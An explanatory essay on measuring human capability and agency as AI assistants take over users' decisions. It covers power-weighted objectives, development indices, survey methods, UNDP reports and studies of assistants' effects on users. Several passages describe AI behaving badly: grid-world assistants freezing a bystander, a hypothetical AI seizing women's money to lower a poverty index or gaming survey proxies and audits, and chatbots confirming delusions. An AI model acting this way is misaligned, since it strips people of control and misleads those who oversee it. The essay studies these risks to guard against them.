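I₁ is the first person's power, I₂ the second's, and so on. ξ sets how strongly the total favours the people with the least power. If ξ = 1, and Anna has 1 bit of power and her neighbour has 3, the total is −log₂ (1/2 + 1/8), or about 0.68. If the AI moves one bit from the neighbour to Anna, each has 2 bits and the total rises to 1. The AI would make this change even though it reduces the number of goals the two can attain, adding each person's count, from ten to eight.

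The formula gives special protection to a person's last bit, which is the difference between having two guaranteed options and having one. If ξ is 2, no gain to three other people who also have one bit each can justify taking it away. If ξ is 10, no gain to 1,023 others can. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may look extreme and defend it on the grounds that everyone should have certain minimal rights. This protection would rule out making one person a prisoner for the convenience of many. It could also stop an AI from doing a great deal of good if that meant taking power from someone who had very little to begin with.

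Most assistants today work for one user and have no such rule. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects other people, using simulated five-by-five grid worlds that each contained a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a target square, which moved whenever they got there, while the assistant moved boxes that could block their way. The assistant tried either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. A bystander counted as disempowered if she had less empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted randomly.

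They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost out.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

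The two objectives gave similar results for weaker assistants but very different results for stronger ones. An assistant that served the user's goal and could freeze the bystander disempowered her in nearly every layout. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as interference. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze her, because its calculation already assumed that she would move at random. So a more capable assistant does not have to be worse for bystanders, but its objective matters more.

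Some of the harm came from the assistant getting in the way. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's target for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that would have freed her because the user had nothing to gain from it. Whether this failure to free her counts as disempowerment depends on the comparison. An assistant that ignores her looks harmful next to one that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free her, but she might have lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

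As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 further layouts, in 106 of which an assistant maximising only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached her targets more often and the user less often. Both changes were statistically significant, but Yang and colleagues do not say how much the user lost.

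Adding the two scores gives both people equal weight, whereas Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more weight to the person with less power. Both rules become harder to apply as the number of bystanders grows, because both require information about what each bystander can do. Since the user pays for the assistant, she has a reason to prefer one that ignores everyone else. Companies would probably protect bystanders only if the law required every company to do so.

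## What development economists learned from measuring capabilities

An AI that maximises a measure of Anna's power uses its own model of the world to work out what she could do. Development economists have had to learn what people could do from the people themselves, usually with a questionnaire. They have done this on a large scale since about 1990, and their mistakes are useful to anyone who plans to give a machine a capability standard to optimise.

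Capabilities are hard to measure mainly because they include things a person could do but never does. Two women may both tell an interviewer that they did not vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one may have been free to vote and chosen not to. The other may have stayed at home because she risked being attacked on the way. To distinguish them, the interviewer has to learn what would have happened if they had tried to vote.

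Most official statistics therefore use functionings as stand-ins for capabilities. This works fairly well for extreme poverty, because hardly anyone who can feed her children lets them go hungry. It works less well for richer people, who leave more things undone by choice, so the statistics understate what they can do. The same statistics would overstate what Anna can do, because she eats well, lives in a good house and never misses a payment, but these results depend on her AI's abilities rather than her own.

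### The Human Development Index

The economist Mahbub ul Haq launched the Human Development Index (HDI) in 1990, in the first Human Development Report of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Sen helped him design it, despite his own doubts about reducing so much to one number. Haq wanted a figure simple enough to compete with national income for attention.

The Human Development Index combines health, education and income. UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) describe each part as a proxy for capabilities in that area. To put the parts on the same scale, UNDP sets a minimum and a maximum for each and calculates where a country falls between them. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* gives the current limits: 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, 0 and 18 years for the schooling a child can expect, 0 and 15 years for the schooling adults have had, and $100 and $75,000 for income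 per person.

Suppose a country has a life expectancy of 65, nine years of expected schooling, six years of average adult schooling and an income of $5,000 per person.

- **Health:** (65 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.692
- **Education:** (9/18 + 6/15) / 2 = 0.45
- **Income:** (ln 5,000 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.591

UNDP uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar does less to expand the capabilities of someone who already has many. It then takes the geometric mean of the three parts:

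HDI = (0.692 × 0.45 × 0.591)^(1/3) = 0.569

Until 2010, UNDP calculated the Human Development Index as the ordinary average of its three parts, so a high score in one could fully make up for a low score in another. It now uses the geometric mean, which is lower when the scores are uneven. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a geometric mean of 0.62.

A country full of people like Anna could score a perfect 1 on the Human Development Index, since they could be long-lived, well schooled and rich while AI systems ran their lives. UNDP also tried to measure freedom, with a Human Freedom Index in 1991 and a Political Freedom Index in 1992, but dropped both after governments objected. Companies would probably object just as strongly to a published score for how dependent their customers are.

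### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines health and income implies a price for a year of life expectancy, even if its designers never chose one. The price is the extra income that would keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's director of development research, calculated this price for each country after UNDP adopted the geometric mean.

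In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) put the index's price for a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. If a policy in Zimbabwe had raised average income by 52 cents a year and shortened the average life by a year, the index would have risen. Income per person was 460 times higher in the richest country than in Zimbabwe, but the price of a year of life was more than 17,000 times higher. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries.

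The current formula has the same feature. The table shows how much extra income would make up for a fall in life expectancy from 65 to 64 in three invented countries.

| Income per person | Extra income needed | As a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $3 | 1.6% |
| $5,000 | about $465 | 9% |
| $60,000 | about $9,400 | 16% |

Losing the year lowers the health score from 45/65 to 44/65, so the income score has to rise by one forty-fourth, or 2.3 percent, to compensate. In the poorest country the income score is only about 0.1, so a few dollars are enough to raise it by 2.3 percent.

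*Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found that the index also values an extra year of schooling at many times what the schooling would add to people's earnings. This high valuation is less obviously a fault, because education is worth more than the income it brings, but few users of the index would have known about it.

Francisco Rodriguez of UNDP replied that the trade-offs were not relevant to the index and that it was incorrect to calculate them. But he also thought the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found it puzzling that he held both views. Someone who only wants to rank countries can perhaps side with Rodriguez. But if an AI's objective were to raise Zimbabwe's HDI, the trade-offs would determine what it did. It would give up a year of everyone's life for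 52 cents, which no official would do.

Economists have not agreed on a replacement. Ravallion recommended a family of indices developed by Satya Chakravarty. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that these have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly, and shows how to build an index without the assumptions that cause either problem. Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021), in *The Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy index*, start from life expectancy and count a year in poverty as less than a full year. The designers still have to decide how much less, but people can understand and argue about that choice.

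### Counting what people lack

A country's average can hide people who are badly off in several ways at once. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster published a method in 2011 that looks at each person or household separately:

1. For each indicator, such as nutrition or schooling, set a level below which someone counts as deprived.
2. Give each indicator a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A person's score is the total weight of her deprivations.
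3. Choose a second cutoff, and count as poor everyone whose score reaches it.
4. Multiply the share of people who are poor (the headcount, H) by the average score of those people (the intensity, A).

The best-known application is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which UNDP and researchers at Oxford have published since 2010. It has ten indicators of health, education and living standards, and counts people as poor if their deprivation score is at least one third. According to UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* (December 2026), the number of people in multidimensional poverty has risen for the first time since measurement began.

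The global index has no indicator for control over one's life. The following invented example adds one and keeps the index's cutoff of one third.

| | Nutrition (1/3) | Schooling (1/3) | Clean water (1/6) | Control of own money (1/6) | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | deprived | – | deprived | – | 1/2 | yes |
| Bina | deprived | deprived | deprived | deprived | 1 | yes |
| Anna | – | – | – | deprived | 1/6 | no |
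| Dina | – | – | – | – | 0 | no |

Two of the four women are poor, so H = 0.5. Their average score is A = (1/2 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, and the index is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

Multiplying by intensity gives a government credit for helping the worst off. If Bina gets clean water, she is still poor, so the headcount does not change, but her score falls to 5/6 and the index to 0.333. A government judged by the headcount alone would do better by ignoring her and concentrating on Asha, who is closer to the cutoff.

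Suppose an AI's task is to lower this index. It gives Asha enough food and clean water but takes over her money, and together these changes reduce her score from 1/2 to 1/6. It gives Bina food, schooling and water and keeps control of her money, so she also ends up at 1/6. It could then take over Dina's money as well without changing the index. None of the four women would control her own money, but none would count as poor, and the index would be zero.

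Counting everyone with any deprivation as poor would not solve this. The index would fall from 0.42 to 0.17 under that rule, because the gains in food, schooling and water would outweigh the loss of control. The rule would also label people poor because of one answer, which could be a mistake or reflect a choice such as fasting. A better safeguard would be to make control a separate requirement that no other gain can offset, like London and Heidari's minimums. It would also help to publish the share of all people who lack each thing, whether or not they count as poor. In the example, this would show that every woman had lost control of her money.

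### Asking people what they could do

Researchers can ask people about their capabilities instead of inferring them from functionings. Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast developed a questionnaire for adults, ICECAP-A, which health economists use to compare treatments and services. Its five questions cover feeling settled and secure, love and friendship, independence, achievement and enjoyment. Each has four possible answers, which for independence range from being able to be completely independent to being unable to be independent at all. The score runs from 0 to 1, with weights from a survey of the British public.

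If Anna gave the best answer to four questions and the worst to the one about independence, she would score about 0.8. The British weights give independence slightly less value than feeling settled or having love and friendship. A helper could therefore raise an anxious, lonely person's score by befriending her and taking over her affairs. Some questions are also worded in terms of feelings, which brings the questionnaire close to a satisfaction standard.

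In 2009 the economist Paul Anand and his colleagues published a more detailed survey of British adults, with more than 60 indicators based on Nussbaum's list (whose contents philosophers dispute). Some questions are about obstacles, such as whether anything prevents people from moving home and, if so, whether the reason is money, family responsibilities or something else. A question like this suits Anna much better than a general one about independence, because it makes her think about a particular thing she might do and what would stop her.

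Anand and colleagues found that capabilities in many areas of life were linked to life satisfaction, after allowing for differences in personality. So people who are doing well by one standard are often doing well by the other. We cannot tell from their data whether this would still hold for people whose helper was working to keep them satisfied.

Asking people about their capabilities does not stop adaptation from affecting their answers. Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In that survey, 48.5 percent of widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows in India were a particularly deprived group. Sen later pointed out that people in Kerala report more illness than people in Bihar although they live much longer. People in Kerala have more education and better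 medical care, so they probably notice more illness and expect better health. Self-reports can therefore understate deprivation among people who have adapted to it and overstate it among people whose expectations have risen.

Gary King and colleagues tested a partial remedy in 2004. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted a long-ruling party out of office. The researchers then had everyone rate short descriptions of imaginary people on the same scale. One described a man who lacks clean water, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares and suffers in silence. About 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After the researchers used these ratings to adjust the scale, the Mexicans ranked higher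 than the Chinese.

Anna could rate such descriptions too. If she gives herself eight out of ten for control, and gives the same score to an imaginary man whose AI holds his money and door keys, her eight means something different from most people's. The method corrects for how people use a scale, but not for false beliefs. If Anna wrongly believes she could manage without her AI, she will rate the man accurately and herself too highly.

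### Asking who decides

Surveys of women's position in the household come closest to measuring what Anna has lost, because they ask who makes decisions. The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, launched in 2012, applies the Alkire-Foster method to farming households. It covers decisions about production, control over resources and income, community leadership, and time use. A woman counts as empowered if she does well enough on indicators that carry at least 80 percent of the weight. A smaller part of the index compares her with a man in the same household.

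The original version also measured autonomy by asking why a woman farmed as she did, since she might be following her own values, avoiding punishment or trying to please somebody. Her answers could show whether she agreed with her husband or feared him. This measure is close to what Sen calls the process aspect of freedom. But the questions were hard to ask and answer, and the designers left autonomy out when they shortened the index in 2015. A version published in 2019 restored it, using short stories about people with different motives. Anyone who shortens a capability survey for AI users will face the same pressure to drop the questions about control, because they are harder to ask than questions about health or money.

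Amber Peterman and colleagues examined survey questions about women's decision-making in evaluations of cash and food aid in Ecuador, Uganda and Yemen. They also ran survey experiments in which different women got different versions of the questions. They found that the ranking of women by decision-making power depended heavily on how researchers constructed the measure. For example, researchers have to choose whether a woman counts as more powerful if she decides alone or if she decides together with her husband. Deciding alone can be a sign of power, but it can also mean that nobody else will do the work.

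The same ambiguity would arise with AI. Suppose researchers survey Anna about who decides how to invest her savings, and she answers that she and the AI decide together. She may mean that they discuss every option, or that it sends her a plan once a year and she presses a button to approve it. If researchers count both as shared decisions, they could report that millions of people who only press the button have kept control.

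Husbands and wives also often disagree about who makes decisions. In Bangladesh, Kate Ambler and colleagues found that wives were more likely to report joint decisions and husbands more likely to say that they decided alone. The disagreements were too large and too systematic to be random mistakes. Researchers studying an AI could compare people's answers with a log of its actions, but the log would not show anything the AI did to shape a decision before Anna made it.

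Seema Jayachandran and colleagues looked for a short set of survey questions that would match long interviews as a measure of women's agency. They interviewed 209 married women in the Indian state of Haryana and coded each interview for how much agency the woman had. The women also answered a large set of ordinary survey questions, and the researchers used machine learning to find the five that best predicted the interview scores. An index built from those five tracked the scores as closely as one built from all the questions.

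So a short module can do as well as a long one if researchers choose the questions by testing them. But the match with the interviews was far from perfect, and five questions that work for married women in Haryana may not work elsewhere. These studies suggest that surveys can detect large differences in agency between groups. They are much less reliable for ranking individuals or for detecting the small changes from year to year that matter if an AI is gradually taking over.

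### When schools pursued enrolment

Economists have also seen what happens when governments treat a proxy as a goal. In 2000, United Nations members promised that every child would complete primary school by 2015. Enrolment was the easiest part to count, and in developing regions it rose from 83 to 91 percent of primary-age children. This was an achievement, because children kept out of school have little chance of learning to read.

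Many children who got into school did not learn to read. In rural India, about 97 percent of children aged 6 to 14 were enrolled throughout the early 2010s. But between 2010 and 2014, the share of fifth-year pupils who could read a second-year text fell from about 54 to 48 percent, according to surveys by the education charity Pratham. Part of the fall may be due to a new law that stopped schools from making weak pupils repeat a year. In Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, three quarters of third-year pupils could not understand a sentence such as "The name of the dog is Puppy", according to the World Bank's 2018 World Development Report.

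Some of the enrolment figures were also wrong. Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman found that after Kenya abolished school fees and began paying schools for each pupil, the enrolment that schools reported diverged from household survey figures. Schools had a financial reason to exaggerate, and their reports misled the ministry.

A country can raise its HDI by enrolling more pupils even if they learn nothing, because UNDP calculates expected schooling from current enrolment rates. If the country in the earlier example raised expected schooling from nine years to twelve in this way, its HDI would rise from 0.569 to 0.602. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global index rose by about 0.005 a year before 2020, so this gain would equal more than six years of global progress at that rate.

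### Giving the index to an optimiser

Governments have many concerns besides their position in a ranking, but an AI with an index as its objective would keep searching for ways to raise it, including ways no official would consider. Its developers can anticipate some of these by repeating Ravallion's exercise before release. They would calculate how large a loss in each component could be offset by a small gain in another, especially for people who have very little. For example, they can use a spreadsheet to check whether the index would rise if Anna lost control of her savings but slept slightly better.

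Developers would also have to record who does each task. An index entry such as "pays her bills on time" describes a functioning, and Anna achieves it whether she or the AI pays the bills. Each year, auditors could watch a random sample of users pay their bills, choose a doctor or plan a journey with the AI switched off. The tasks would have to vary, or the AI could coach people for the test, as schools do, and Anna would learn only how to pay one electricity bill.

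Proxies that have worked for years can fail once an AI starts to optimise them. The five questions from Haryana predict the interview scores because nobody was trying to improve the women's answers when they gave them. Suppose researchers used a similar module to ask Anna whether the AI consults her before large purchases. The AI could start consulting her every time and still buy what it had already chosen, which would improve her answer without changing her position. Researchers would need to continue interviewing some people at length, keep the results out of the AI's training, and replace the questions when they stopped predicting the interview scores.

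The AI and the company that sells it should not collect the data, for the same reason that Kenya needed household surveys as well as school registers. Anna talks to her AI all day, so it could influence her answers without falsifying anything. An independent interviewer who speaks to her alone would reduce that risk, though ten years with the AI would still have strongly influenced how she sees her own life.

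A different approach is to simulate what people could do. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) proposes this for homelessness policy in Barcelona, where the number of people sleeping rough rose from 658 in 2008 to 1,063 in 2022. It translates the capability approach into a Markov decision process, a standard machine learning model in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions. The actions open to a simulated person are her capabilities, and the ones she takes are her functionings. Conversion factors become the probability that she can turn a resource into an action.

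The model would also let a person's actions change her resources and conversion factors, so it could represent Ruth losing the ability to cook. But somebody has to supply the probabilities. Researchers can compare the simulation with what people do, but they have much less evidence for checking its predictions about actions nobody took. If an AI ran the simulation to judge its own effect on people and overestimated what they could do, the error would count as an improvement in their lives.

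### UNDP on AI and choice

*A matter of choice*, UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, is devoted to AI and uses "agency" in much the same sense as Sen. It argues that machines should not make decisions just because they seem capable of it, and that people should hand over a decision only if doing so expands their agency and freedom.

Weather forecasts pass this test easily. Few people want to study raw weather data, and a forecast helps them decide whether to carry an umbrella or when to plant crops. A machine that instantly and irrevocably decides whether someone is a combatant or a civilian is at the other extreme. People could not know whether actions such as carrying a backpack or going out at night might count against them, so they would hardly be free to do anything.

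Anna's case is harder because each decision she handed over may have passed the test, even though together they took away her control of her life. UNDP warns about cumulative consequences. It also warns that someone who is comfortable delegating a choice today may not notice when the machine starts to choose differently. But it doesn't explain how to apply its test to a series of decisions. One way would be to judge the whole series at once, as with Ruth's meal service.

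UNDP also argues that AI cannot reliably choose for people according to their values, because it "can observe only our actions not our preferences". That claim is too strong for a chatbot, since users tell it what they want. But their statements are open to the same biases as survey answers, and their actions reveal little about the options they turned down, just as functionings reveal little about capabilities.

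For the report, UNDP surveyed people in 21 countries about how much freedom of choice and control they had over their lives. The table gives the share who answered 8, 9 or 10 out of 10, both for today and for five years from now as AI becomes part of daily life.

| Countries, by HDI | High control today | High control expected in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| High | 56.5% | 57.5% |
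| Very high | 45.4% | 32.1% |

Only people in the most developed countries expect to lose control. UNDP suggests that they may have had more exposure to AI, but says the causes are unclear. The figures are people's own forecasts, so they measure worry about AI rather than its effects. They are still a useful baseline, because most people answered before they came to depend on AI as Anna has. If scores on the same question are higher in 2035, researchers will have to work out whether people have kept control or have lost it and no longer miss it.

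UNDP wants developers to supplement today's AI benchmarks with measures of what a system contributes to human development. It also wants education to focus on what pupils learn as well as on years of schooling, though its own index measures education by years of schooling.

Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London, objects that UNDP's account of AI as a matter of choice leaves out who is choosing. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises his critique. He argues that a worker dismissed by an algorithm took no part in any shared decision about AI. By his count, UNDP's text makes AI the subject of a sentence about twice a page, but it mentions the firms that build AI only in passing. According to figures that UNDP itself cites, one company makes 92 percent of the chips used to train AI, and three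 companies provide 67 percent of cloud computing.

He also questions UNDP's hope that AI will "augment" workers. An architect who tests designs with AI gains discretion, but a council officer who used to write replies to residents and now approves AI drafts has lost some. An index of output would record both as more productive. Researchers would have to ask who decides the content of the work, such as what goes in a reply, to tell the two cases apart.

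UNDP published its next Human Development Report on 1 December 2026. Its theme is people and nature, and neither its summary nor the press release mentions AI. The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress on record outside the pandemic years. The report introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories, which measures whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded. UNDP could build a similar index of whether people can still run their own lives without AI, but it would first have to survey people and ask them to try doing so.

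## What AI assistants do to users' abilities and decisions

Researchers can study how AI assistants affect people by reading users' conversations with them, or by taking the assistant away and testing what users can still do. No study has yet followed users for as long as Anna has lived with her AI, but the existing studies are long enough to check whether people notice when help leaves them less able to think or act for themselves.

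### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

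People's values are seldom clear from a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. If a user lets Claude decide whether her partner is a good person, they count this as potential disempowerment even if she would have reached the same conclusion alone. They used one model to filter out irrelevant conversations and another to rate the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on such a short scale.

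Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder problems were much more common in some areas. The potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

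These rates are per conversation, not per person. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who starts ten a day, or 3,650 a year, would have two or three severe distortions of reality a year. The real risk is very uneven. Sharma and colleagues didn't link conversations by the same person, so they can't tell whether many users have an occasional bad conversation or a few have them constantly.

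Some users reported sending a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretting it and saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Signs of actual harm to people's beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of actions they regretted appeared in 0.018 percent. The true rates are probably higher, since many people would not return to tell Claude that its advice had gone wrong.

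A capability standard would judge some of these users differently. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values, whereas a capability standard would first consider that he is locked in. They would flag Anna because she hands over decisions in most areas of her life, but they would count her as actually disempowered only if her AI misled her or acted against her values. They would therefore not count her as actually disempowered if the AI knew her values perfectly and made every decision according to them.

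### What users thought of it

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true whether the potential was for Claude to distort the user's picture of reality, judge right and wrong for them or take over their decisions.

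Ratings also stayed above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement, probably because regret was one of the signs of this. People therefore seem to give an assistant low ratings when they can see the harm, such as a message that ended a relationship, and high ratings when they can't. Anna's situation mostly involves harm she can't see.

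The ratings are limited evidence because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may sometimes want to defer to someone. The share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment rose over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

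Thumbs-up ratings matter because developers often train models using a preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, then used a preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but the answers it chose were about as disempowering as those picked without it. Training with such a model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not fix it either.

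### Testing whether assistants support agency

Developers would need a test that shows the problem before they release a model. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) provides one that covers six behaviours. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately by acting on her environment. The table gives the average score of the 25 models tested.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What earns a high score | Average |
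|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about a usual benefit such as money | Helping her act on that value | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | Pointing it out | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and says she will act on it | Leaving the decision to her | 39% |
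| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Helping her work it out | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be her boyfriend or financial adviser, for example | Declining and explaining its limits | 33% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and rated their quality. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar messages and used one from each group. Another model, o3, then scored each answer, starting at ten points and making deductions. Under "encourage learning", for instance, an assistant loses seven points for giving the final answer.

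As a check on the scoring, 468 people assessed 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, o3 agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. So the model is a reasonable stand-in for a group of people, but people disagree a good deal about what supports agency.

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, scoring 60 percent against 18 percent for xAI's. But they did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25 percent against 56 percent for Meta's, and tended to steer users with unusual values towards the conventional benefit. An assistant can therefore refuse to make Anna's decisions and still be paternalistic about what is good for her, which a single score for agency would not show.

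Sturgeon and colleagues see a tension between supporting agency and training models to follow instructions. xAI's Grok did well on the four behaviours that mostly fit with following instructions, and worst on leaving decisions to users and maintaining social boundaries, which both require resisting instructions. More capable models were not reliably better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent.

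That tension is partly a dispute about paternalism. If a tired adult asks an assistant to choose between two jobs, refusing may protect her agency, or it may leave her without advice she had good reason to want. The benchmark cannot determine which, because it scores one reply to an imaginary user and does not measure what a real person can do afterwards. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that others may define agency differently, and warn developers against treating the scores as a target. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings may not hold for current ones.

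### When AI does the practice

To find out what people can do after using an AI assistant, researchers have to test them without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports a field experiment that did this with nearly a thousand high school students. It took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. Some classes practised with textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a tutoring version. Teachers had instructed the tutor to give hints instead of answers and had supplied it with the correct solutions.

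During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with textbooks, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, while the tutor's users scored about the same as that group. Most students with the ordinary chatbot had just asked for the answer, which it got right only 51 percent of the time. They thought they had learned as much as everyone else.

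A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the loss. It would also have exaggerated the tutor's benefits, because the tutor's users believed they had done better in the exam than they had. The experiment cannot show whether the hints or the correct solutions protected these students, since they got both. It covered one subject at one school and measured only what students had learned that day.

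Adults who already have related skills can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about four points lower on average, out of 27, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

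Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
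| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and learned more. Still, having the AI write the code did not itself prevent learning, since the two people in the group with the highest average did that and then made sure they understood the code.

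*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes three larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants solved problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. They could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay.

| Last three problems, without AI | Solved: had used AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: never had AI |
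|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved was six percentage points, down from 17, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

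In that second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, although the groups had done about equally well on the first test. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* acknowledges that the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and that the test came immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade within hours or grow with daily use.

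How easily people can get help also seems to matter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They requested help more often when it was easier to get, and those who requested it did worse in the final round. This comparison alone does not show that the help caused the poor results, because people who struggle with puzzles may also ask for more help. But a household AI like Anna's takes no effort to consult, and people in the study asked most when help was easiest to get.

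### When AI teaches

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT and other AI tools. All the students then took a short test without help. Those who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they still scored 5.1 points higher, and the essays they wrote without AI were clearer and more relevant than the other group's.

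These students used an ordinary chatbot, as the Turkish students had, so the software alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the AI did different parts of the work. In Turkey it solved the problems, which was the skill the exam tested. For the undergraduates it did some of the drafting, which left them more time to read and search for information about the topic. They most often asked it to explain a concept. Students who mainly had it write for them produced better essays only while they had AI.

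The undergraduates also enjoyed the work more with AI, and those who had used it estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately. Satisfaction therefore rose along with capability. The trial has its own weaknesses: it took place at a single selective college, some students broke the rules on the first test, and the gains tended to be larger for students who already had good grades.

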